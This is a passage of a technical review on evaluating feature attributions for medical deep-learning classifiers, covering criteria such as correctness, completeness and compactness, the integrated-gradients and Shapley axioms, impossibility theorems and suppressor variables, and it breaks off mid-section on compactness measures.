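# Evaluating feature attributions in medical deep learning: coherence, completeness, compactness, continuity and correctness

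## What feature attributions are and the five criteria for judging them

A feature attribution is a set of scores, one for each input to a machine-learning model, meant to express how much that input contributed to a particular prediction. The inputs may be the pixels of a scan, the time points of an electrocardiogram (ECG) or the laboratory values in a patient's record. For images, researchers usually overlay the scores on the picture in colour and call the result a saliency map or heatmap. Many medical classifiers are deep neural networks, and a doctor can't follow their reasoning by looking at their millions of parameters. Attributions have become a common way to explain these networks' predictions. Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020), in *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis*, say this is because attribution methods are easy to use, since a researcher can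 apply one to a finished network without altering it.

One example of such an explanation is the heatmap that an early pneumonia detector produced alongside its prediction. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a 121-layer network on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays, to output the probability that a patient has pneumonia. On 420 test images, the network scored 0.435 on F1, a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, while four radiologists averaged 0.387. One published heatmap is for a patient with pneumonia in more than one part of the lungs, and a radiologist wrote in the caption that the model correctly detected the disease in the left lower and right upper lobes.

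A radiologist can confirm that the bright areas of the map contain disease, but the map doesn't prove that the network computed its probability from those areas, or that it didn't also use some of the dark ones. A single map also can't show whether a nearly identical X-ray would get the same map. The bright areas are broad, and a doctor may want to know which part of a lobe affected the probability.

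Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether predictions with sensible-looking maps are more likely to be right. They used ChestX-ray14 and X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi, with a network of the same 121-layer design and a second model of a newer type. They scored each map by dividing the share of its attribution that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies. For the 121-layer network at the training hospital, the correct finding scored higher than the false one in 48% of pairs, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. In Hanoi it scored higher in 62% of pairs, compared with 69% when the model's own confidence was used as the score. Most false findings had maps as anatomically plausible as those of correct findings.

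### How the methods compute their scores

Given a model f and an input x with d features, every attribution method produces d numbers that divide the credit for the output f(x) among the features (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). The methods differ in how they compute these numbers.

The simplest attribution method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. One forward and backward pass through the network gives this rate for every pixel. Many versions drop the gradient's sign, so evidence for a disease and evidence against it look alike on the map. Gradient maps also tend to be speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to many copies of the image and averaging their gradients.

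A gradient describes only how a network's output responds to very small changes in the image. If the network already gives pneumonia a probability close to 1, its output may barely respond to a small change in the pixels that led to that prediction. Integrated gradients addresses this by starting from a baseline, a reference input such as a black image. The method changes the baseline into the patient's X-ray in small steps, averages each pixel's gradient over those steps, and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change.

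Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output score. A fixed rule divides the score among the neurons of the last layer according to how much each contributed, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it, and so on down to the pixels. The rule is designed to keep the total constant from layer to layer.

Grad-CAM, which produces a large share of medical heatmaps, goes back only as far as the network's last convolutional layer. This layer holds a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each of which has high values wherever some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM multiplies each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the grids up, discards negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Rajpurkar and colleagues used its predecessor, class activation mapping, which takes the weights directly from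 the network's final layer: M = Σₖ wₖfₖ, where fₖ is the k-th feature map and wₖ its weight for the disease. Chapagai and colleagues point out that, for networks of this design, Grad-CAM gives the same map up to a constant factor, with the negative values removed, and that the full map is the class score, minus a constant, spread over the image. In their study the grid had 10 × 10 cells for an X-ray of 320 × 320 pixels, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, and the heatmap's smooth contours come from the enlargement.

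Occlusion needs no access to the network's interior. *Development of a Prognostic AI-Monitor for Metastatic Urothelial Cancer Patients Receiving Immunotherapy* used a simple version on scans of patients with advanced bladder and urinary-tract cancer. It set one patch of the scan to zero, ran the model again, recorded the absolute difference in the prediction, and moved the patch along until it had covered the whole scan. This requires one run per patch. According to Singh and colleagues, covering single pixels can take several hours for one image, so most researchers cover larger squares.

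Because occlusion removes one patch at a time, it can miss the joint effect of several patches. If either of two shadows on the lung is enough for the diagnosis, covering one changes nothing, and both get a score near zero. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, address this by treating features as players who join a team one after another. A feature's score is the average change in the output when it joins, taken over all possible orders. There are far too many orders to try them all, so software such as SHAP approximates the average. The method also needs a value to stand in for each absent feature. This value can be drawn at random from other patients, or chosen from values that are likely given the features still present. Sarpong and Commey note that the two choices give the same scores only when the features are statistically independent, and laboratory values in a patient record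 seldom are. LIME, a related method, hides random combinations of image segments, fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses that model's weights as the scores.

Attention maps come from transformers, the newer type of model in the study by Chapagai and colleagues. A vision transformer cuts the X-ray into patches (a 20 × 20 grid in that study) and at each layer computes weights that set how much each patch draws on every other. Attention rollout combines the weights of all layers into one map. These weights are an intermediate step of the computation, so a high weight does not necessarily mean that the patch pushed the output towards the disease.

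Each method thus depends on a decision that the finished heatmap does not show. Sarpong and Commey, who consider no method free of assumptions, list five such decisions: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to compare the input with, along what path the input changes, which altered inputs count as close to the original, and what quantity the method passes back through the network. Two methods can therefore give different maps for the same prediction even if neither contains an error.

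### Five criteria in place of a right answer

Researchers can check a classifier's diagnosis against a biopsy or the consensus of several radiologists, but an attribution usually has no such reference. A radiologist's outline of the pneumonia describes the patient, whereas the attribution is supposed to describe the network. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet and counted 6,963,081 parameters in their version, and nobody can work out the joint effect of these parameters by inspecting them. The correct attribution also depends on the baseline. A pixel may contribute a lot compared with a black image and almost nothing compared with an average patient, so there is no definite answer until someone chooses the baseline.

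Researchers therefore judge attributions by the properties a good one should have. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, listed twelve, which they named the Co-12 because each begins with "Co". They took the properties from conceptual papers on what makes an explanation good, tried to cover as many of the proposals as possible, and merged those that differed only in name. They then used the list to sort the evaluation methods in 361 papers. A title search of twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 had produced 606 papers, and they kept the 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated a way of explaining a model. None of the conferences is a medical one, which may be part of the reason medical studies often use other words for the same properties.

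Correctness is how truthfully an explanation describes the model, which Nauta and colleagues shorten to "nothing but the truth". It does not measure whether the model is right. If a network mistakes the shadow of a rib for a tumour, a correct attribution highlights the rib.

Completeness is the extent to which the explanation covers what the model does. Nauta and colleagues distinguish completeness about the model's reasoning from completeness about its output. A printout of every parameter and multiplication would be fully complete about the reasoning but useless to a doctor. Attributions are complete about the output, in a narrow numerical sense, if their scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its output for the baseline. Grad-CAM discards negative values, so it leaves out all the evidence that counted against the disease.

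Continuity requires that the explanation change little when a small change in the input barely affects the model's response. If a slight shift in contrast changes the prediction from pneumonia to healthy, the attribution may change too, and perhaps it should.

Compactness concerns the size of an explanation. Nauta and colleagues ask for explanations that are sparse, short and free of repetition, because people can take in only a limited amount of information. This goal conflicts with completeness, since a map that shows every region with some influence on the output may well cover most of the film.

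Coherence is agreement with background knowledge, beliefs and general consensus. In medicine, this generally means agreement with clinicians or guidelines. Nauta and colleagues class coherence as a property that concerns the user, compactness under presentation, and the other three under content. Coherence is therefore the only one of the five criteria whose assessment depends on who is judging.

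The remaining seven properties are consistency (identical inputs get identical explanations), contrastivity (the explanation separates one outcome from another), covariate complexity (how understandable the features are), composition (the explanation's format), confidence (whether the explanation includes a measure of certainty), context (relevance to the user's needs) and controllability (whether the user can correct the explanation or interact with it).

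No single criterion is sufficient, and an attribution can meet several and still mislead. For example, a program could draw the same small outline around the base of the right lung on every X-ray with a positive pneumonia result. The outline would be compact, and it would be continuous because it never changes. A radiologist would find it reasonable on many films, but it would contain no information about the network.

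### A wrong explanation or a wrong model

Suppose the heatmap for a pneumonia prediction is bright in one corner of the X-ray, outside the lungs. Either the attribution method is wrong or the network really did use that corner. Nauta and colleagues stress that nobody can tell which by looking at the heatmap, and Singh and colleagues call this a main obstacle to evaluating attributions on medical images.

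Zech and colleagues obtained maps of this kind from a network with a different task. They trained it to recognise which of three hospital systems an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). On individual X-rays, the heatmap was brightest over a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. This made no anatomical sense, but it probably described the network truthfully, because the tokens differed between hospitals. The description was also far from complete. The example maps were designed to show only the most influential regions, but when Zech and colleagues divided the NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

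The result matters for pneumonia because 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital were positive for it, against 1.2% of those from the NIH. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone reached an area under the curve of 0.861, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A pneumonia network trained on X-rays from both hospitals could therefore improve its predictions by using the token, without using the lungs at all. A doctor who then blamed the explanation method for the odd heatmap would miss the flaw in the network.

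Something similar happened with COVID-19 classifiers. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) describes a study by DeGrave and colleagues in which classifiers relied on regions outside the lungs for most images. The researchers used both saliency maps and generative networks, which synthesise images. The generative networks were important because a sceptic could have blamed the attribution method for this finding if it had come from saliency maps alone.

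People are less likely to notice the opposite failure because the map looks fine. Nauta and colleagues cite experiments by Adebayo and colleagues in which saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and has learned nothing about the classes. On a chest X-ray, outlines follow the ribs, heart and diaphragm, so a viewer who expects to see anatomy in the map will find it there.

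A map can also be accurate when the prediction is wrong, which is how Chapagai and colleagues explain many of their false findings. In a confident false alarm, the network computes strong evidence for a disease, and that evidence lies in the chest just as it does when the disease is present. The map may accurately show where the evidence is without indicating that the patient is healthy.

For these reasons, a high coherence score cannot replace a test of correctness. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) measures how well attributions for ECG classifiers cover the part of the heartbeat that diagnostic guidelines specify, but states that high coverage proves neither that the model reasons in the guidelines' terms nor that the attribution is faithful to the model. In a brain MRI experiment, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026)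 compares an ordinary network with one also trained to keep its explanations consistent when the image is transformed. The share of maps whose brightest point fell on the lesion was 27% for the ordinary network and 36% for the other. Three tests altered the image to check whether the network depends on the highlighted regions. One favoured the new network, one favoured the ordinary network, and one showed no difference. This is only one case study, but it shows that coherence and correctness can change independently.

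### Words that change their meaning

The vocabulary of this field is unsettled enough to cause misreadings. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, decided against a systematic literature search because the terms were so varied and so often ill-defined. They proposed their own scheme, in which an interpretable explanation has clarity (it gives a single rationale, similar for similar cases) and parsimony (it is not too complex). A faithful explanation has completeness (it provides enough information to compute the output) and soundness (it is true to the model).

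The four conditions that Markus and colleagues set map fairly well onto the Co-12. Soundness corresponds to correctness and parsimony to compactness, while clarity covers continuity and also requires an unambiguous message. Completeness has the same name in both, but their version is very hard to meet, since few heatmaps would let anyone recompute a probability. Coherence has no counterpart, so an explanation can meet all four conditions and still make no sense to any radiologist. That is defensible if the model itself makes no sense.

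"Robustness" has at least three senses. In many papers it means continuity, the stability of a map under small changes to the input. In others it means consistency across training runs, or whether two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points get the same attributions. A method can be perfectly stable for each of two networks and still highlight different regions in each. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), which takes its criteria from the Co-12, evaluates continuity and deliberately leaves out agreement between models. The broadest sense is general trustworthiness, which describes systems and models rather than their explanations. Markus and colleagues follow a European Commission expert group in using "robustness" for systems that are safe, secure and reliable, and elsewhere apply the word to a model whose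 performance does not depend on the input data.

"Coherence" is the more confusing term, because its second meaning is so similar to the first. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) introduced a combined score for heatmaps, the ADCC, with "coherency" as one of three components. Miguel, Neves and colleagues (2025) applied the score to microscope images of tissue in *Entropy-Regularized Attention for Explainable Histological Classification with Convolutional and Hybrid Models*. To compute coherency, they multiply the image by its own heatmap, which leaves only the highlighted parts visible, then generate a second heatmap from the masked image and correlate the two. A high value means that the two heatmaps are similar. The calculation doesn't use a pathologist's opinion, and a map fixed on a stain artefact could score well. The 40% coherence that Miguel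 and colleagues report for one model on lymphoma images therefore doesn't estimate how often the map agreed with an expert. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) also describes coherency as the stability and self-consistency of a map. Coherence in the Co-12 sense is often called plausibility, which is less open to confusion.

"Faithfulness" and "fidelity" usually mean correctness, but they often include completeness as well. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a breast MRI study, requires a faithful explanation to identify all the image regions that substantially influence the output (completeness) and no others (correctness). A map that marks only one of two influential regions is correct but incomplete, and a single faithfulness score would not show which criterion it failed.

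A study that chooses a single criterion must still decide how to calculate it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines three common measures of faithfulness. Infidelity is the error in using attribution scores to predict how the output responds to changes in the input. Sufficiency is the drop in the output when only the highlighted features are kept, and comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed. These measures can rank the same two explanations of a prediction in opposite order.

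## What theory shows about completeness and its limits

Take a hospital model that puts one patient's risk of death at 30% and an average patient's at 10%. An attribution that is complete in the narrow sense divides the difference of 20 percentage points among the patient's features, for example 12 for a high lactate level, 11 for age and −3 for healthy kidneys. For a model F, a patient x, a baseline x′ and scores a₁ to a_d, the rule is

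a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d = F(x) − F(x′).

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, list several names for this sum rule: "completeness", "summation to delta" and, from cooperative game theory, "efficiency". The rule is useful because it gives the scores a unit, so a score of 12 means 12 points of risk. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), a score's size and sign get their meaning from this rule. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider it clearly desirable when people use the model's output as a number, as they do with a risk score, and not only to pick the most likely label.

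### Methods that obey the sum rule by construction

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to obey the rule. The score of feature i is

aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. At any point on this path, adding up (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F/∂xᵢ over all features gives the rate at which the output is changing, and adding up that rate along the whole path gives the total change. The proof needs little more than a continuous output with a gradient almost everywhere, which standard networks have. In practice a computer replaces the integral with 20 to 300 steps, so the scores miss the total by a little, and a large miss means that the steps were too coarse. That is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it can't tell anyone whether the credit went to the right features.

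Shapley values satisfy completeness for a simpler reason. If the features switch from their baseline values to the patient's values one after another, the resulting changes in the output add up to the whole difference. This holds for every order, so it also holds for Shapley values, which average each feature's changes over all orders. When the baseline is a group of patients instead of a single input, the scores add up to the patient's output minus the group's mean output. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) derives this result for integrated gradients.

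Ancona and colleagues show that the common version of layer-wise relevance propagation they study satisfies completeness with an all-zero baseline if the network has no bias terms (constants added at each neuron) and its neurons output zero for a zero input. Plain gradients do not satisfy completeness, because they can be zero where the output has levelled off, even if it has risen far from its baseline value.

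### How the baseline changes the answer

A small example shows what the rule does and doesn't determine. Let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, and let the patient have the values 2 and 3, so that the output is 6. The first baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which rises from 0 to 3 along the path and averages 1.5. Multiplying this by 2, the change in x₁, gives a score of 3. The gradient for x₂ is x₁, which averages 1, and multiplying this by 3, the change in x₂, also gives a score of 3. The scores add up to 6, as completeness requires.

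Gradient times input, which takes less computation, uses only the gradient at the patient's own values. It gives 3 × 2 = 6 for x₁ and 2 × 3 = 6 for x₂. The total is 12, twice the output.

If the baseline moves to (1, 1), where the output is 1, the scores must add up to 5. Along the new path, x₂ averages 2 while x₁ changes by 1, so x₁ scores 2, and x₁ averages 1.5 while x₂ changes by 2, so x₂ scores 3. The sum rule still holds, but x₂ now ranks above x₁ instead of tying with it, although neither the model nor the patient has changed. Shapley values match integrated gradients for both baselines.

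Even with a fixed baseline, two methods that satisfy completeness can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign ½ to each feature, because the output stays at zero until both features have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

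They advise choosing a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself, and they suggest a black image for pictures. A black image is harder to defend for medical images. It does not represent a healthy chest, for example, and the network has probably never seen one in training. The formula also multiplies each gradient by xᵢ − xᵢ′, so with a black baseline any black pixel gets a score of zero, however the network uses it. The main sign of a collapsed lung on an X-ray is a dark band of air around the lung, so a map with a black baseline will tend to give that band too low a score. Using an average patient as the baseline avoids this problem, but the scores then explain why this patient's prediction differs from the average one. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting choices of this kind.

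A more basic weakness of the sum rule is that it allows credit to go to an input the model does not use. Suppose we add such an input, x₃, and assign 0 points to x₁, 0 to x₂ and 6 to x₃. The explanation is false even though the total is correct. On a scan, this would be a heatmap that puts all the credit on a corner that does not affect the network's output. A separate axiom, which Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(b) and others call the dummy axiom, rules this out by requiring a score of zero for any feature on which the function does not depend. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom, as do Shapley values if absent features take fixed baseline values. Shapley values may not satisfy it if the software instead fills in absent features with values that are likely given the features still present. An unused x₃ that is strongly correlated with x₁ then helps to predict x₁ and so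 receives some of its credit, while the total remains correct.

### Sensitivity-n

The sum rule only requires the scores to add up to the drop in output when every feature is removed at once. Ancona and colleagues generalised it to sets of any number of features. An attribution satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, their scores add up to the drop in output when those features are set to the baseline, which is zero in their study. When n is the total number of features, this is the sum rule. When n = 1, each score must equal the effect of removing that feature alone, which is how single-feature occlusion defines its scores.

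In the product example, no attribution can satisfy both sensitivity-1 and the sum rule. Setting x₁, x₂ or both to zero takes the output from 6 to 0. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires a score of 6 for each feature, while the sum rule requires the scores to total 6. Gradient times input exceeds that total, but its scores correctly give the effect of removing either feature alone. They count the same 6 points twice because each feature has an effect only when the other is present. One number per feature cannot represent such interactions. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they examined, including integrated gradients and occlusion, satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear or behaves as if it were.

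A method's summed scores can still approximate the change in a network's output when features are removed, and Ancona and colleagues measured how well. For each input and each set size n, they drew 100 random sets of features and correlated the summed scores with the change in the output. They averaged the results over a thousand inputs per dataset, using networks that classified handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews. Occlusion of single features did best for very small sets but got steadily worse as the sets grew, while integrated gradients worked better for the joint effects of many features. On a shallow network for film reviews, all the methods gave nearly the same scores because the network was almost linear.

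None of these datasets was medical, but the dependence on n matters for a scan because radiologists are interested in features such as a shadow on the lung, which covers thousands of pixels. A map that predicts the effect of removing one pixel very well may still be bad at predicting the effect of removing the whole shadow.

### A correct total is not a full description

A second model, G(x₁, x₂) = 1.5x₁ + x₂, also outputs 6 for the same patient, and integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) again attributes 3 to each feature. Someone who sees only the prediction and its attribution therefore cannot tell the two models apart. Yet they respond differently to changes in x₁. If x₁ falls to zero, the product falls to 0 but G falls only to 3, and if x₁ rises by one unit, the product rises by 3 and G by 1.5.

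An attribution can therefore account for the whole output and still omit most of the reasoning, such as whether the model multiplies or adds. Nauta and colleagues note that the type of explanation researchers choose largely determines how much of the reasoning it can convey, and that researchers often judge this aspect only qualitatively. A heatmap, for example, can convey only one number per pixel. "Completeness" also has other meanings. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the share of the truly predictive features that an attribution reveals. When a study reports that an attribution is complete, it may therefore mean only that the attribution's values add up to the output.

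### The impossibility theorems

Many users want to know what would happen if a feature changed, such as whether the predicted risk would fall if a laboratory value came down, or whether the output would change if someone erased the watermark from an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that any complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than guessing at such questions.

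They treat the user's conclusion like a diagnostic test. The user sees only the attribution and must decide between two descriptions of how the output responds as one feature varies within a set distance of the patient's value, such as "rises" and "falls". Sensitivity is the rate of correct answers under one description and specificity is the rate under the other, each taken for the model where that rate is lowest. By the theorem, specificity can never exceed 1 − sensitivity. If a rule is right at least 90% of the time for every falling model, it is right at most 10% of the time for some rising model. A user can do as well by guessing at random without the attribution.

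The theorem applies to methods that are complete, meaning they obey the sum rule, and linear. A method is linear if, when a model merely adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the patient's value, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image usually does. Second, the class of models must be able to combine the behaviour in question near the patient with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can.

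The proof can be illustrated with a single laboratory value that is 0 at the baseline and 1 for the patient. Model A's output equals the value. Model B's output rises twice as fast, reaches 1.5 at a value of 0.75, then falls at the same rate to 1 at the patient's value. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the patient, so every complete method must give the laboratory value a score of 1 in both. Yet a slightly higher value would raise model A's prediction and lower model B's. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features. They fix any behaviour they like near the patient, then change the model further away until the feature's score takes any value they choose.

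The plain gradient, which breaks the sum rule, distinguishes the two models: it is 1 for A and −2 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Completeness is a drawback here because a complete method has to account for a distant baseline, so the model's behavior between the input and that baseline affects the score. Their warning also applies to a published study of cancer trials, in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival result, an inference the theorem does not allow.

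A result about the least favourable model may have little bearing on the networks people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time, recorded the true response and checked whether the attribution had predicted it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. For integrated gradients, an all-zero baseline was generally worse than one with every feature at its minimum, and Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to know the right baseline in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model. The image experiments are limited as evidence for medicine because the networks classified digits, clothing and small photographs,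 and each test changed a single pixel, whereas a doctor would ask about a region. The theorem itself extends to groups of features.

One reply is that these methods were never meant to predict the effect of a change. Ancona and colleagues had already distinguished that purpose from measuring past contributions, using a formula for a person's future capital, 1.05 × the first investment + 10 × the second. If someone has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, 105,000 of the resulting 115,000 dollars come from the first, but the next dollar should go into the second. Complete attributions measure past contributions, and the theorem does not show that they do so incorrectly. It does mean that a doctor can't read a high score for potassium as a sign that lowering potassium would lower the predicted risk.

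Another option is to restrict the models. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of possible models beyond what the prediction alone does. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model is known only to be differentiable, and SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Gradients become informative if the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small, and SHAP does if the tree is shallow. A developer could also state that an explanation holds for a neighbourhood of similar patients, not just one. Günther and colleagues argue that without an assurance of this kind, these explanations are no basis for an audit. Their framework covers tabular data, so its application to scans is still open.

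Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing the model directly instead of using attributions. To find out whether ten watermark pixels matter, one can vary them and see whether the output changes. If the output has a known limit on how fast it can change (a Lipschitz bound), about 20,000 runs of the model can detect an effect of more than 1% with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. This is feasible for ten pixels, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

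More recently, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be complete, faithful to the model and stable when the model is retrained. Complete here means only that the ranking puts every feature in order. If systolic and diastolic blood pressure are almost interchangeable inputs, one training run may rely on the systolic value and the next, equally accurate, on the diastolic one. A ranking that stays the same must then be wrong about one of the two models. Averaging over many models solves the problem by ranking the two features as tied. The theorem is about a feature's overall importance in a model and doesn't directly cover the heatmap of one patient. The paper also wrongly describes the result of Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but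 integrated gradients has both properties.

### Suppressor variables

So far the question has been whether an attribution describes the model. A feature can also play a real part in the model's calculation and have nothing to do with the disease. The standard example, which Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse in detail, translates easily to a scanner. Let

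x₁ = disease signal + scanner noise,
x₂ = scanner noise.

The signal is 1 in patients with the disease and −1 in everyone else. For example, x₁ could be the brightness of a spot in an organ and x₂ the brightness of an empty corner of the image. The corner contains no information about the disease, so a model given only x₂ could do no better than chance. But the best model is x₁ − x₂, which cancels the noise and recovers the disease signal perfectly. A feature like x₂, which improves the prediction without being predictive on its own, is called a suppressor variable.

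If a patient with the disease has a scan with a noise value of −2, then x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −2, and the model correctly outputs 1. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives −1 to x₁ and +2 to x₂. The sum rule holds, but in the map, the empty corner appears as strong evidence for the disease and the organ as evidence against it. If the noise had been +2, the scores would have been 3 and −2, so their signs would have reversed even though the disease and the prediction were the same.

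*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a less artificial example of a suppressor, in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model corrects for age, and age is therefore given some of the importance. Wilming and colleagues also analysed the case in which the noise in x₁ and x₂ is only correlated. The best model then weights x₂ by −c·s₁/s₂ relative to x₁, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. With a correlation of 0.9 and three times as much noise in x₁ as in x₂, the suppressor x₂ has 2.7 times the weight of x₁ in absolute value, so looking only at the top-ranked feature would mean looking only at the suppressor.

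In this setting, gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, the usual forms of SHAP and standard layer-wise relevance propagation all give x₂ a nonzero score. A few methods give it exactly zero, including the pattern method, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. These methods use the statistics of the training data, whereas most of the others depend mainly on the model. The analysis covers only a linear model with two features, and Wilming and colleagues don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the disease.

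Whether it is right to highlight x₂ depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes influence on the model's decision from a statistical relation to the target. The corner, x₂, influences the decision but has no statistical relation to the target. Overwriting x₂ in the file changes the output, and the model makes more mistakes without it. An attribution that highlights x₂ therefore meets the definition of correctness, and will pass tests that remove features.

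Haufe and colleagues do not think that is enough. They argue that people who use attributions to check a model, discover causes of disease or choose treatments assume that a highlighted feature is statistically associated with the target. They make this association a formal requirement, and most popular methods fail it. They also question whether the model "uses" x₂ at all. If the scanner becomes noisier, x₁ and x₂ rise together and the output does not change. Only an artificial change to x₂ alone affects the output, so one could equally say that the model is immune to the noise.

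Both positions are reasonable because they serve different users. A developer who wants to know which inputs the model can do without needs to see x₂. A doctor who sees a bright empty corner may reject an excellent model or start looking for disease there. The doctor's suspicion would often be justified. The metal token in the X-rays of Zech and colleagues also produced a bright corner, but it was a confounder, a feature linked to pneumonia only through the hospital. A model that relies on such a token may fail at another hospital, whereas removing the noise reading x₂ makes a model worse everywhere. The heatmap looks the same in both cases. Highlighting x₂ therefore describes the computation correctly, but it doesn't show the role x₂ plays, which the doctor most needs to know.

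Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley* that features can be informative only in combination. Checking whether each highlighted feature predicts the disease by itself would therefore miss some informative features, although it would accept the token and reject the noise reading. Suppose a disease occurs when exactly one of two independent markers is positive, and each is positive in half of all patients. Neither marker alone helps predict the disease, so the check would reject both, even though together they determine it.

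Martin and Haufe propose using causal knowledge instead. Their example is a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. One would expect a reading of 133 from a healthy person after 120 grams, or from a person with diabetes after 20 grams. A large breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely for a given reading, and ordinary Shapley values make carbohydrates look protective. The modified version computes how informative each feature is about the disease when the others are set from outside instead of observed, and carbohydrates then score zero. This requires a diagram of what causes what, which is easy to draw for breakfast and blood glucose, but nobody has one for the pixels of a chest X-ray.

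## Measuring compactness from the map alone

A 320 × 320 chest X-ray has 102,400 pixels, and an attribution that obeys the sum rule may give every one a nonzero score. Nauta and colleagues ask for compactness because no doctor can take in that many numbers. Compactness matters even more when time is short. *Explainable Image Classification with Reduced Overconfidence for Tissue Characterisation* (Roddan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents heatmaps designed for surgeons to consult during brain operations. A small bright area is plausibly quicker to read than a wide one, but the medical studies below computed compactness from the map and did not time anyone reading it.

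Compactness is the easiest of the five criteria to compute because the calculation needs only the scores.

### Four measures on two small maps

Suppose a heatmap divides the chest into four regions. An even map gives each region 0.25 of the total attribution, and a concentrated map gives them 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

The simplest measure counts the features whose scores reach a cutoff. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), which scores the words and word fragments of a text, computes the share of features with an absolute score of at least 0.1. Lower is better, except that a share of zero means no feature stood out. The result depends heavily on the cutoff. At 0.1, all four regions count in both maps. At 0.2, all four count in the even map and one in the concentrated map. At 0.3, no region of the even map counts, so the most diffuse map possible gets the lowest share.

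Entropy needs no cutoff. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) first turns the scores a₁ to a_d into shares that add up to 1, and then takes the entropy of the shares:

pᵢ = |aᵢ| / (|a₁| + … + |a_d|),  H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. The even map has an entropy of 2 bits. The concentrated map has about 1.36 bits, with 0.36 from the large region and 0.33 from each of the others. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of regions in an even map with the same entropy, which is about 2.6 for the concentrated map.

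The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, rises as the attribution becomes more concentrated. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) applied it to attributions in order to compare models trained in different ways. In the form that *H-Sets* (2026) gives, with the shares sorted from smallest to largest,

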